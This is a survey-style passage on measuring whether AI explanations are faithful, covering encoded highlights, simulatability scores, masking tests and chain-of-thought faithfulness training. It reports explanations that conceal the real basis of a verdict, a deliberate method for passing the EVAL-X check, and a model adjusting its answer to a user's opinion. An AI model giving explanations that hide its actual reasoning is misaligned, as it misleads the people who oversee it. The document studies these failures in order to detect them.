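ROAR may not expose such a code, because a new model trained on the selected features can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead built an evaluator called EVAL-X. During training, they keep or hide each feature by a coin toss, independently of the input. The positions of the gaps therefore carry no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn to predict the label from the visible values. The experimenter then gives EVAL-X the features the selector chose and compares its accuracy with that of the system's own predictor.

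| System | Accuracy of its own predictor on digits | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own system. Its predictor trains on random masks, as the evaluator does, and its selector has to find features that help this predictor. The selector gains nothing by encoding the label in its choice of features, because the predictor never learns from those choices. This design also gives REAL-X an advantage in the table, because its predictor is nearly a copy of the evaluator.

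Two radiologists also compared the four systems on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether the marked regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. These ranks are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

Joint training can also produce explanations that leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image and pass on only that image, so troponin never appears in the explanation. The predictor infers whether troponin was abnormal from which image it received. In artificial data with such a feature, three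 jointly trained systems selected it in 24 to 62% of cases, and REAL-X selected it every time.

However, a separately trained predictor has to predict well from any subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training and instead changes the value that replaces hidden features. Its example is a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If the system always replaces a hidden temperature with 0, it can make 0 mean "warm" by hiding the temperature only on warm days.

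Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random draws from the same feature, so a hidden temperature looks like an ordinary one. It also hides features by degrees:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x is the real value, x̂ the random draw and m a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the importance of the feature. This keeps the whole system differentiable, so that both networks can train together by ordinary gradient methods.

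The guarantee against leakage holds only if the drawn values fit those that remain visible. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature separately, which can produce unlikely combinations, such as a temperature of 30 °C in a northern January. A predictor could in principle learn to spot these, but it would first have to learn how all the features are normally related. The researchers found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

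### Highlights made for a known label

Random masks stop an evaluator from learning a code, but the label can still influence which evidence a highlight includes. In most common methods, such as LIME and the Shapley-value method SHAP, the user names a class and the method finds the features that support it. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call such methods class-dependent and warn against giving them the correct label when testing them.

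They describe a patient whose discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. The summary includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". A highlight made to support the label "readmitted" may leave out "denies", because that word counts against the label. The remaining text mentions chest pain, and the chance of readmission may now appear to be 80%. If the patient was readmitted, the highlight seems to predict the outcome better than the full summary.

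Jethani and colleagues proved three results about this effect.

- Some class-dependent methods, given the correct label, produce highlights that predict it better on average than the whole input does.
- A method whose highlight does not depend on the choice of class can never do this on average.
- If a method explains the class that the model predicted, it no longer uses the correct label, but for some inputs its highlight can make the predicted class look more probable than the whole input does.

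A highlight can seem to contain more information about the label than the text it comes from. Suppose, for example, that film reviews calling the acting "wonderful" and the plot "dull" are positive half the time. An evaluator given both words assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5, so the average log₂ probability is −1. Suppose also that a review is 90% likely to be positive given only "wonderful", and 90% likely to be negative given only "dull". If a method with access to the label shows "wonderful" for positive reviews and "dull" for negative ones, the evaluator always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the average rises to −0.15.

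A method that does not know the label has to make the same choice for both kinds of review. If it always shows "wonderful", the correct label gets 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time, for an average score of −1.74. This is worse than showing both words, which agrees with the second result. The extra information in the first case came from using the label to choose the word.

The effect also appeared in tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. In all three, many class-dependent methods with access to the correct label scored higher with a few top features than with the full input. Part of this excess could arise because the evaluator happens to perform better on short inputs. Jethani and colleagues estimated this part with methods that do not use the label, whose scores should never exceed the full-input score. A few did slightly, but by less than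 the class-dependent methods.

Making highlights for the model's predicted class removes the leak from the average score, but the highlights can still mislead a reader. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 52% risk of death for a patient, and a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted notes. The highlights may leave out evidence that the patient will survive, even though the model gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability.

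Their alternative values a set of features s by how closely it reproduces the model's whole distribution over classes:

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | features in s)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the probabilities from the full input and those from the highlight. For the discharge summary, a highlight that raises the chance from 55% to 80% has a value of −0.23 bits. A highlight that keeps "denies" and leaves the chance at 55% has a value of 0, the maximum. When all methods used the predicted class or no class, methods of this kind scored best on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP scored best on the discharge summaries.

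### Encoded highlights that pass the EVAL-X check

The clinical experiments show that an evaluator trained on random masks can still give high scores to one-sided evidence. Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited this. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and built a highlight from it, using no other information about how the classifier had reached that prediction.

One method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. If the verdict is positive, the highlight consists of the words in the review with the highest ratio of positive to negative occurrences. Anyone who knows which highlights stand for which verdict can recover the verdict from the highlight. But the evaluator, EVAL-X, has also learned the words' ordinary associations, so it reaches the same verdict without knowing the code.

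Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy of 92.5% as a sign of encoding. With a single word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5%, so the check detected the encoding. With 10 words, accuracy was 83.7%, just enough to pass, and with 100 words it was 92.4%.

A second recipe uses an evaluator to choose the highlight. Someone with a copy of EVAL-X can search the review for any one word that produces the desired verdict and use it as the highlight. Without a copy, they can train similar evaluators on the same data and choose the highlight by combining their votes. Highlights chosen with four such evaluators passed the check at lengths of 50 words or more.

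Some of these highlights may contain good reasons for the verdict, since words such as "wonderful" suggest a positive review. But they would be identical for any two classifiers that reached the same verdict, however differently they worked. A high EVAL-X accuracy therefore cannot show that a highlight is faithful to a particular classifier. Hsia and colleagues conclude that new methods should not be optimized for either EVAL-X or the ERASER benchmark's scores.

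### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, answered by defining the fault precisely. A highlight consists of values and of a choice to show those values. It encodes if the choice reveals something about the label beyond what the values reveal:

p(label | values, and the method chose to show them) ≠ p(label | values).

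In a simple example, a method shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. The choice of feature reveals whether pneumonia is likely, even though neither height nor hair colour helps predict it.

A less obvious case uses three fair coin tosses a, b and c, each worth 0 or 1. The label has a 90% chance of equaling a if c = 1, and a 90% chance of equaling b if c = 0. A method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. Someone who learns only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 70%, because half the time the label depends on b instead. As in the troponin example, someone who also knows that the method chose to show a can infer more, in this case that c = 1, and should raise the probability to 90%.

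ROAR gives this method a perfect score. When c = 1, the method removes a, leaving b and c, which carry no information about the label. EVAL-X does better, but its result depends on how one interprets it. The table compares three highlights, scoring each by the average log₂ p for the correct label.

| Highlight | Probability that EVAL-X gives the favoured label | Accuracy | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
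| c together with a or b, whichever matters | 0.9 | 90% | −0.47 |
| a or b, whichever matters, without c | 0.7 | 90% | −0.64 |
| Always c | 0.5 | 50% | −1.00 |

Accuracy is the same with and without c, so a check for a drop in accuracy misses the problem. The score in bits does differ between the two. Puli and colleagues proved that a highlight with the best possible score of this kind never encodes, a property they call *weak detection*. But in practice people want short highlights. If only one feature is allowed, no highlight can reach the best score, and the encoding highlight scores higher than "always c", which doesn't encode but is useless.

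The same thing happened with REAL-X. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on similar data, at least 80% of its highlights followed the encoding pattern. In a picture task where a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label, REAL-X always showed the relevant animal and left out the colour. Training the predictor on random masks prevents a private code, but a selector can still use information that it leaves out of the highlight.

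Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(choice; label | values).

In the coin example, the choice of what to show adds about 0.15 bits of information about the label for someone who already knows the value shown. With α = 20, which Puli and colleagues use in their experiments, the encoding highlight's score falls from −0.64 to about −3.6. "Always c" has no penalty, so it stays at −1. For a large enough α, every encoding highlight scores below every non-encoding one, a property they call *strong detection*.

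One drawback of strong detection is that it ranks a useless highlight above one that shows relevant evidence but conceals a single feature. The penalty also has to be estimated with trained models, and when α is large, a small error in the estimate can give a low score to a highlight that doesn't give away the label. As with EVAL-X, the score describes the data if the evaluator learns from the true labels, and the model if it learns from the model's outputs. Only the second is relevant to faithfulness to the model.

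Puli and colleagues also tested highlights that the language model Llama 3 wrote for its own verdicts. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers prompted the model to list every word it had based its verdict on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The highlights scored −2.78 in natural-log units, where anything below −0.69 indicates encoding.

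## Free-text explanations scored by whether they help a second model predict

Because removing an explanation written after the answer cannot change that answer, researchers test free-text explanations by showing them to a judge and measuring whether they help it predict what the model answered. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and the explanation's score is the gain in the judge's accuracy:

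gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The judge sees the question both times, and the second figure comes from the control condition.

### Why restating the answer scores highest

Suppose a judge can correctly guess a model's answers to multiple-choice questions 70% of the time from the questions alone. With explanations that give the model's real reasons, the judge might be right 85% of the time, a gain of 15 percentage points. If every explanation instead read "I chose B because B is the best option", with the letter the model chose each time, the judge would always be right, and the gain would be 30 points, the largest possible.

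Discarding every explanation that reveals the answer would leave very little to test, because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. In their 2020 work on simulatability, Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another.

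Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed three corrections that still score an explanation by whether it helps a second model predict, but try to discount the effect of leaked content. Newer tests measure something else.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

The first correction, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* or LAS, sorts the cases into two groups. The judge tries to name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question, and if it succeeds, the case counts as leaking. Let c be 1 when the judge is right and 0 when it is wrong. For a question x with an explanation e,

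gain = c(x, e) − c(x)

LAS = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in the other cases).

In an invented test of 100 cases, 80 leak and have an average gain of 0.28. The other 20 have an average gain of −0.05, so those explanations slightly misled the judge. The ordinary average is (80 × 0.28 − 20 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.214. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.28 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.115.

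Hase and colleagues trained four versions of the language model T5 to answer questions and explain their answers, each in a different way, and used another copy of T5 as the judge. On the commonsense questions, the judge predicted 92.3% of one version's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. But that version's explanations had a leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. The version with the highest LAS, 10.3, wrote an explanation for every possible answer and then chose between them.

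Three of the researchers also took the judge's place in 600 cases. They could name the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as not leaking, so the split depends on how well the judge can infer answers from explanations. Because LAS weights the two groups equally, a few cases in the smaller group can shift the score. In the invented test, one more correct prediction among the 20 raises LAS by 0.025, compared with 0.006 for one more among the 80. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

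### REV and the empty restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each explanation with an empty one that only turns the question and answer into a statement. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the empty version is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is this restatement, r the explanation and y the answer, then

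REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

The two probabilities come from two judges, one trained with explanations and one without. If the judge without explanations gives the answer a probability of 0.5 from the restatement alone, and the other gives it 0.8 when the explanation is added, REV is 0.47 in natural-log units. An explanation that just repeats the restatement should score about zero. REV is a form of conditional mutual information that counts only the information a particular kind of language model can extract from the text.

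On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with detailed human explanations, empty restatements had a low REV but a high LAS. Crowdworkers who rated 230 of the examples preferred explanations a model wrote after its answer to those it wrote before. REV was also higher for the explanations written after the answer, but LAS was lower. Human explanations had an average REV of 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on the sentence-pair problems, where many of them follow a template such as "A implies B".

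One weakness of REV is that b already contains the answer, so if the judge can read it there, an explanation has almost no uncertainty left to remove. The judge also sees b in place of the question, so an explanation can score well by supplying the question. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that restating the question scored 0.436, higher than the average for human explanations in any of the three collections they tested.

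### RORA and the judge that ignores giveaways

Jiang and colleagues tried to train the judge to disregard the leak, in three steps.

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and integrated gradients identify the words it relies on. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words are probably giveaways, such as "not" or the answer itself.
2. A text generator rewrites those words once for each possible answer. One version of an explanation might contain "could ride" and another "could not ride", while the correct answer to the question stays the same.
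3. The judge trains on all the versions together and pays a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in another.

The training objective is

loss = Σ [error + λ × (slope of the error)²],

summed over the versions. The slope measures how much the error on that version would change if the judge's predictions became slightly more or less confident. It can be zero for every version only if the same judge suits them all, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The score is then

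RORA = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x).

Blanking out the giveaway words would have been simpler, but the text around a gap can reveal what was removed. In "He ___ eat meat", for instance, "eat" rather than "eats" suggests that the missing words are "does not". Jiang and colleagues found in early experiments that models exploit such clues.

The main test used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanations list relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. A good scoring method should give these facts about the same score with or without "The answer is True" at the end, and give the two empty explanations a much lower score. Each row of the table has its own scale.

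| Score | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Empty restatement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only the full version of RORA passes. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaks. On multiple-choice questions LAS is defined throughout, but the bare answer scores higher (0.506) than the human explanations from ECQA (0.365).

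On the multiple-choice questions, RORA gave empty restatements a score of 0.325, not far below the 0.398 it gave an older collection of human explanations, though ECQA's explanations reached 1.30. If λ is very large, the judge also learns to ignore useful words, and all scores fall towards zero. A more basic limit is that RORA and REV both train their judges on the datasets' correct answers, so a high score does not show what any model relied on. The same is true of EVAL-X when it is trained on true labels.

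### Asking about a changed question

An experimenter can stop the judge from copying the answer by deleting it from the explanation, as Parfenova did with chess moves, or by asking the judge to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the second approach, *counterfactual simulatability*, to free-text explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a judge should expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. The experimenter then checks the prediction by asking the model whether penguins can fly. If the model had only answered "yes" about eagles, the judge would have little basis for a prediction.

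The main score is

precision = correct predictions / changed questions for which the judge can infer an answer.

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions. It rewards explanations that apply to a wide range of cases.

GPT-4, for example, said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84%. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made the models justify answers they had rejected, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations.

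But the judges could use common sense to fill gaps in an explanation, and the experiment had no control condition, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed to a precision of 80%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included the control and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease, and the changed question describes a patient who differs in one or two respects. The judge always sees the model's first answer, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. The score is the share of the judge's errors that the explanation removes:

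normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Averaged over five judges, the models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers limits what any judge can achieve, but Mayne and colleagues estimate this limit at 77.8% for one model that scored 35.6%.

For about 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five judges made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

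### Verbalised attributions and self-written reasoning

Because the judge only needs text, this test can also compare different kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions can't be answered from the passage, and the model should abstain on those. Hong and Roth found influential sentences and words by altering the passage and observing the output, much as in occlusion. They put the results into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and compared these *verbalised attributions* with explanations the models wrote themselves. The judge, GPT-5-mini, had the passage in both conditions.

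| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The rewritten attributions were more fluent than the templates but much less useful than a plainly quoted sentence. Step-by-step reasoning also came first when DeepSeek-R1 judged one model's explanations. Separately, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate a larger model's answers, with or without the larger model's explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation, so quoted sentences may have an advantage only when the judge reads them while making its prediction.

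### Training models to be predictable from their reasoning

This kind of score can also serve as a reward. In 2020, Hase and colleagues used the original question and rewarded explanations that helped the judge, while penalising those that revealed the answer on their own. Leakage fell from 86% to 75% in one system, but with their more stable training method, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

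Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use changed questions instead. In their main setting, they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and a judge reads both and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the judge is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to mention the cue's influence, in up to ten attempts. Training then makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading ones less likely. Training allows the model to keep following the cue as long as the trace reveals it.

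Most cues leave the answer unchanged, so a judge could be right most of the time by never reporting an influence. Hase and Potts therefore use

G = √[hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)],

where the hit rate is the share of real influences that the judge detects. A judge that never reports one scores zero.

For the model gpt-oss-120b, G rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence-pair problems, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A judge that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. In one example, the trained model first gave reasons why eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and answered that eating it was fine.

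The training also worked for new cues of the same general kind, but not for cues *against* an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts trained separately on more varied changes, such as asking about gas mixtures instead of mineral mixtures, and found no transfer between these changes and the cues. Training on the varied changes improved the judge's accuracy by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers, not from the reasoning. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar type of influence rather than to describe their own reasoning in general.

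### What the judge can get from elsewhere

Changing the question does not remove every leak. A judge predicts a model's answer partly by solving the changed question itself, so any text that helps with the task raises the score. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the normalised gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. Across five model families the loss was 1.7 to 4.3 points, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain did not require the model's own explanation. Hong and Roth found a larger difference, with reasoning from their Llama model improving predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2.

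This control may be too strict. If two models reach an answer for the same reasons, an explanation from either can be faithful to both, so swapping the explanations will make no difference. The loss of 1.7 to 4.3 points is better read as the part of the gain that clearly depends on the model's own explanation.

An explanation can also contain the answer to the changed question. Hong and Roth drew both questions from the same passage, and many unanswerable questions in their dataset closely resemble answerable ones. In one of their successful cases, the changed question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the statement that the passage never mentions that office. The judge could conclude from this statement that the model would abstain, but learn nothing about how the model reasons.

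If a changed question is too far from the original, predicting the model's answer depends on beliefs that the explanation never covered. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the judge has to know how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

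The same explanation can seem helpful or harmful depending on the judge's skill. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared the predictions of five judges, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, with and without explanations from two Qwen models. Before the Qwen models were trained, their explanations gave no benefit over the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped the weak judges but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The study suggests that its results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

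Hase and Potts partly address this for their more varied questions by keeping only those on which the model and the judge disagree about the correct answer, so the judge cannot succeed by giving its own answer. With this filter, reasoning traces improved the judge's accuracy by just 1.5 points on two of the datasets before training, and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards.

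## Deleting the answer from an explanation and asking a judge to recover it

One way to stop a judge from copying the answer is to ask about a changed question. A more direct way is to keep the question, delete the answer from the explanation, and ask the judge to work it out from the remaining text. If the judge succeeds, the remaining text may contain reasons for the answer, but it's also possible that the deletion missed text that reveals the answer, or that the judge could have answered without any explanation.

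### Recovering a chess move

Chess suits this design because a program can find moves written in standard notation, and a position fits in one line of text. Parfenova took 200 endgame puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a known solution. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it under three instructions, which asked for a brief explanation, a calculation or a lesson. A *strict mask* then removed move notation and other direct mentions of the move. The judge saw the position and the masked text and had to name the move by its start and end squares, as in "e5e6".

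GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38 to 40% of the moves from its own explanations. As judges of the same texts, Llama-3.3-70B recovered only 7 to 8% and Qwen3-32B 6 to 10%. Longer explanations did not help. GPT-4.1-mini recovered slightly fewer moves from the calculations, which averaged 146 words, than from the brief explanations, which averaged 44.

GPT-4.1-mini may interpret its own phrasing better than other models do. Or it may have picked the same move again from the position alone, regardless of the explanation. This second possibility is plausible because many of its moves were mistakes that it may well repeat but that a different model is unlikely to guess. Only 42 to 59% of its moves were legal, depending on the instruction, and 7 to 10% matched the puzzle's solution.

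Asking GPT-4.1-mini to name a move from the position alone would show how often it picks the same move again without reading an explanation. Parfenova ran that control only with Llama and Qwen, so it is unclear how much of the 38 to 40% comes from the explanations.

### The controls

The control experiment used 50 of the puzzles, with three explanations for each. It also added a *maximal mask*, which removes square coordinates, phrases that link a piece to a square, direct descriptions of a move, and words about promotion (exchanging a pawn that reaches the far side of the board for a stronger piece). The table shows the share of cases in which each judge named GPT-4.1-mini's move.

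| What the judge saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Both judges could identify the move when the text named it, but masking removed nearly all of that ability. The masked explanation raised Llama's score from 4.7% to 7.3% (from 7 to 11 correct answers out of about 150). Neither judge's gain was statistically significant, though a test this small could easily miss a modest effect.

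Llama's 7.3% is more fairly compared with the 4.7% it scored from the position alone than with the 0.7% it scored when also given another puzzle's explanation. The unrelated explanation lowered Llama's score, presumably because Llama tried to apply advice about a different position, so using it as the control makes the improvement look tenfold. LAS identifies leaking cases by showing the judge only the explanation. This is not very informative in chess, because a judge without the board cannot tell which squares a masked description refers to.

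The judges also often failed to return a usable move, and Parfenova counted these cases as wrong. Llama returned a usable move in 51% of cases with the position alone, 44% with the strict mask and 88% with the unmasked text. Among these usable moves, 9.2%, 16.9% and 77.9% were correct. The gain from the masked explanation then looks larger, but the usable moves came from different puzzles in each condition, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

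A second measurement avoids the problem by not asking for a move at all. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, score every legal move in the position. The notation for a move can span several tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so the score adds up their log probabilities:

score(move) = Σ log p(token | position, explanation, earlier tokens of the move).

GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first in 8 to 10% of cases with the position alone, 10 to 14% with a maximally masked explanation and 40 to 60% with an unmasked one. The last figure was probably limited by the list, which contained only legal moves, while about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were illegal. Another puzzle's explanation again worsened the ranking, making the correct move 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to rank in the top three with brief explanations and calculations.

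Llama and Qwen were also very weak players. When they had to choose their own moves for the 200 puzzles, Llama chose a legal one in only 7% of cases and Qwen in 5%. Other models are much stronger. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 559 Lichess puzzles along with the legal moves. The share solved ranged from 5.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 55.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

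A stronger judge would not necessarily score higher from the position alone. GPT-4.1-mini played the solution only about 8% of the time, so a judge that solved every puzzle would match its move only that often. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had written the explanations, the same judge would match many more moves without reading them. Each pairing of explainer and judge therefore needs its own control.

### What a word detector misses

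Parfenova checked the masks by running an automatic detector over 60 explanations to find leftover move notation, coordinates, phrases linking a piece to a square, and promotion words. The detector flagged none of the explanations under the maximal mask. It flagged 56.7% under each of the other three masks (the strict one, a lighter one, and one aimed at coordinates) because they are designed to keep words such as "promotion".

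The zero mainly confirms that the masking program works, because the maximal mask deletes the same kinds of words that the detector searches for. As Parfenova notes, a strategic description can still narrow down the move. For example, if White has only a king and one pawn, the sentence "One more step and the black king will never catch it" clearly points to the pawn move, even though it contains no coordinates or promotion words.

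General chess ideas may give such clues. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its move from 55% of the explanations that mentioned a typical idea, such as promotion or an active king, and from 26% of the rest. Moves whose explanations mentioned such an idea were only slightly more likely to be correct (14% against 11%). This is a correlation, and the move may be easier to guess in positions where these ideas come up.

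It is also unclear whether a mask should remove these words. "Promotion" may give the move away, but it may also be the real reason for the move, so deleting it could remove the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Parfenova describes the maximal mask as conservative for this reason. In the control experiment, the two masks gave almost the same scores with those two judges.

Text can also leak personal information after attempts to remove it. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial tool for deleting personal identifiers left 74% of the information in a medical dataset unprotected. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model could infer demographic attributes from the style of a conversation after all names and explicit disclosures were removed.

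A language model can detect leaked answers better than a word list can. To find where a reasoning trace first reveals its answer, Cheng and colleagues used exact matching only for competition problems with whole-number answers. For two other datasets, where a trace might paraphrase the answer, they used a language model and checked 50 examples from each by hand. But they told the model to report a leak only when the trace explicitly stated the complete answer, so it would not flag clues that together imply the answer.

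### Labels that are present but not needed

Court decisions are a clear example of text that can still contain withheld content after a scan finds none. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) studied classification tasks built from the public court registries of five countries. In one task, a model reads the first 6,000 characters of a French decision and says whether it comes from the Cour de cassation (the highest ordinary court), a court of appeal or a lower tribunal. Decisions usually name the court that issued them. A simple program that searches the first 1,500 characters for the label names gets 84% right, while always giving the same answer gets 33%.

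Ovcharov replaced the label names and their grammatical variants with a placeholder and ran the scan again to check the mask. The scan's accuracy fell to 33%, so by this test the mask had removed the answer. But the nine language models, which had scored 99 to 100% on the original text, still scored between 92% and 99.9%, and the median model lost only 1.1 points. Evidently the models could identify the court from other features of the text.

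The table compares this task with two others, which ask what type of document a Dutch or Polish text is.

| Task | Scan before masking | Scan after masking | Median change for the models, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French court type | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| Dutch document type | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | 47.5 |
| Polish document type | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | 11.6 |

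In the Dutch task, models decide whether a text is a court ruling or an advisory opinion from the Procurator General. With the labels masked, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5's went from 100% to 99.9%. Ovcharov deliberately left in cues that do not state the label, including the name of the Procurator General's office, and the models that kept their accuracy relied on that name. A masked score is therefore an upper limit on what a model can do without looking up the answer.

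The Polish task shows that similar scores do not imply similar methods. With the labels visible, the scan scored 66.5% just by finding the label, and the models scored 67 to 74%. After masking, the scan fell to 33%, but the models still scored 57 to 71%, so they were not relying on the label alone.

A large loss after masking shows that a model depended on the label, unless the mask disrupted the model in some other way. Llama 4 Maverick gave multi-line answers for 65 French decisions before masking and 365 afterwards. Ovcharov's scoring program read only the first line, so part of this model's 6-point loss came from formatting.

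A small loss is harder to interpret, because masking a label tests only whether a model needs it. The models could identify French courts without the name, but they may still have used it when it was there, like the imagined film-review classifier with "wonderful".

### Judges that do not need the model's internal states

A judge may also reach the right answer without using the evidence it is supposed to interpret. In *activation verbalisation*, one model, the verbaliser, describes another model's *activations*, the numbers that model computes internally while processing a text. The verbaliser receives the activations and a question in ordinary language. The equivalent of the position-only control is to give it the original text instead of the activations.

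In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this control for two methods. *Patchscopes* inserts the activation from a single token into a verbaliser with no special training. *Latent Interpretation Tuning*, or LIT, inserts the activations from all tokens into a verbaliser trained to answer questions about them. The questions were about facts relating to things named in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

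| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

LIT did better than the control on some questions. With Llama, for example, it identified an athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the control. But on average the activations gave no advantage, so these questions cannot establish whether a verbaliser extracts any information about the first model beyond the text that model was reading.

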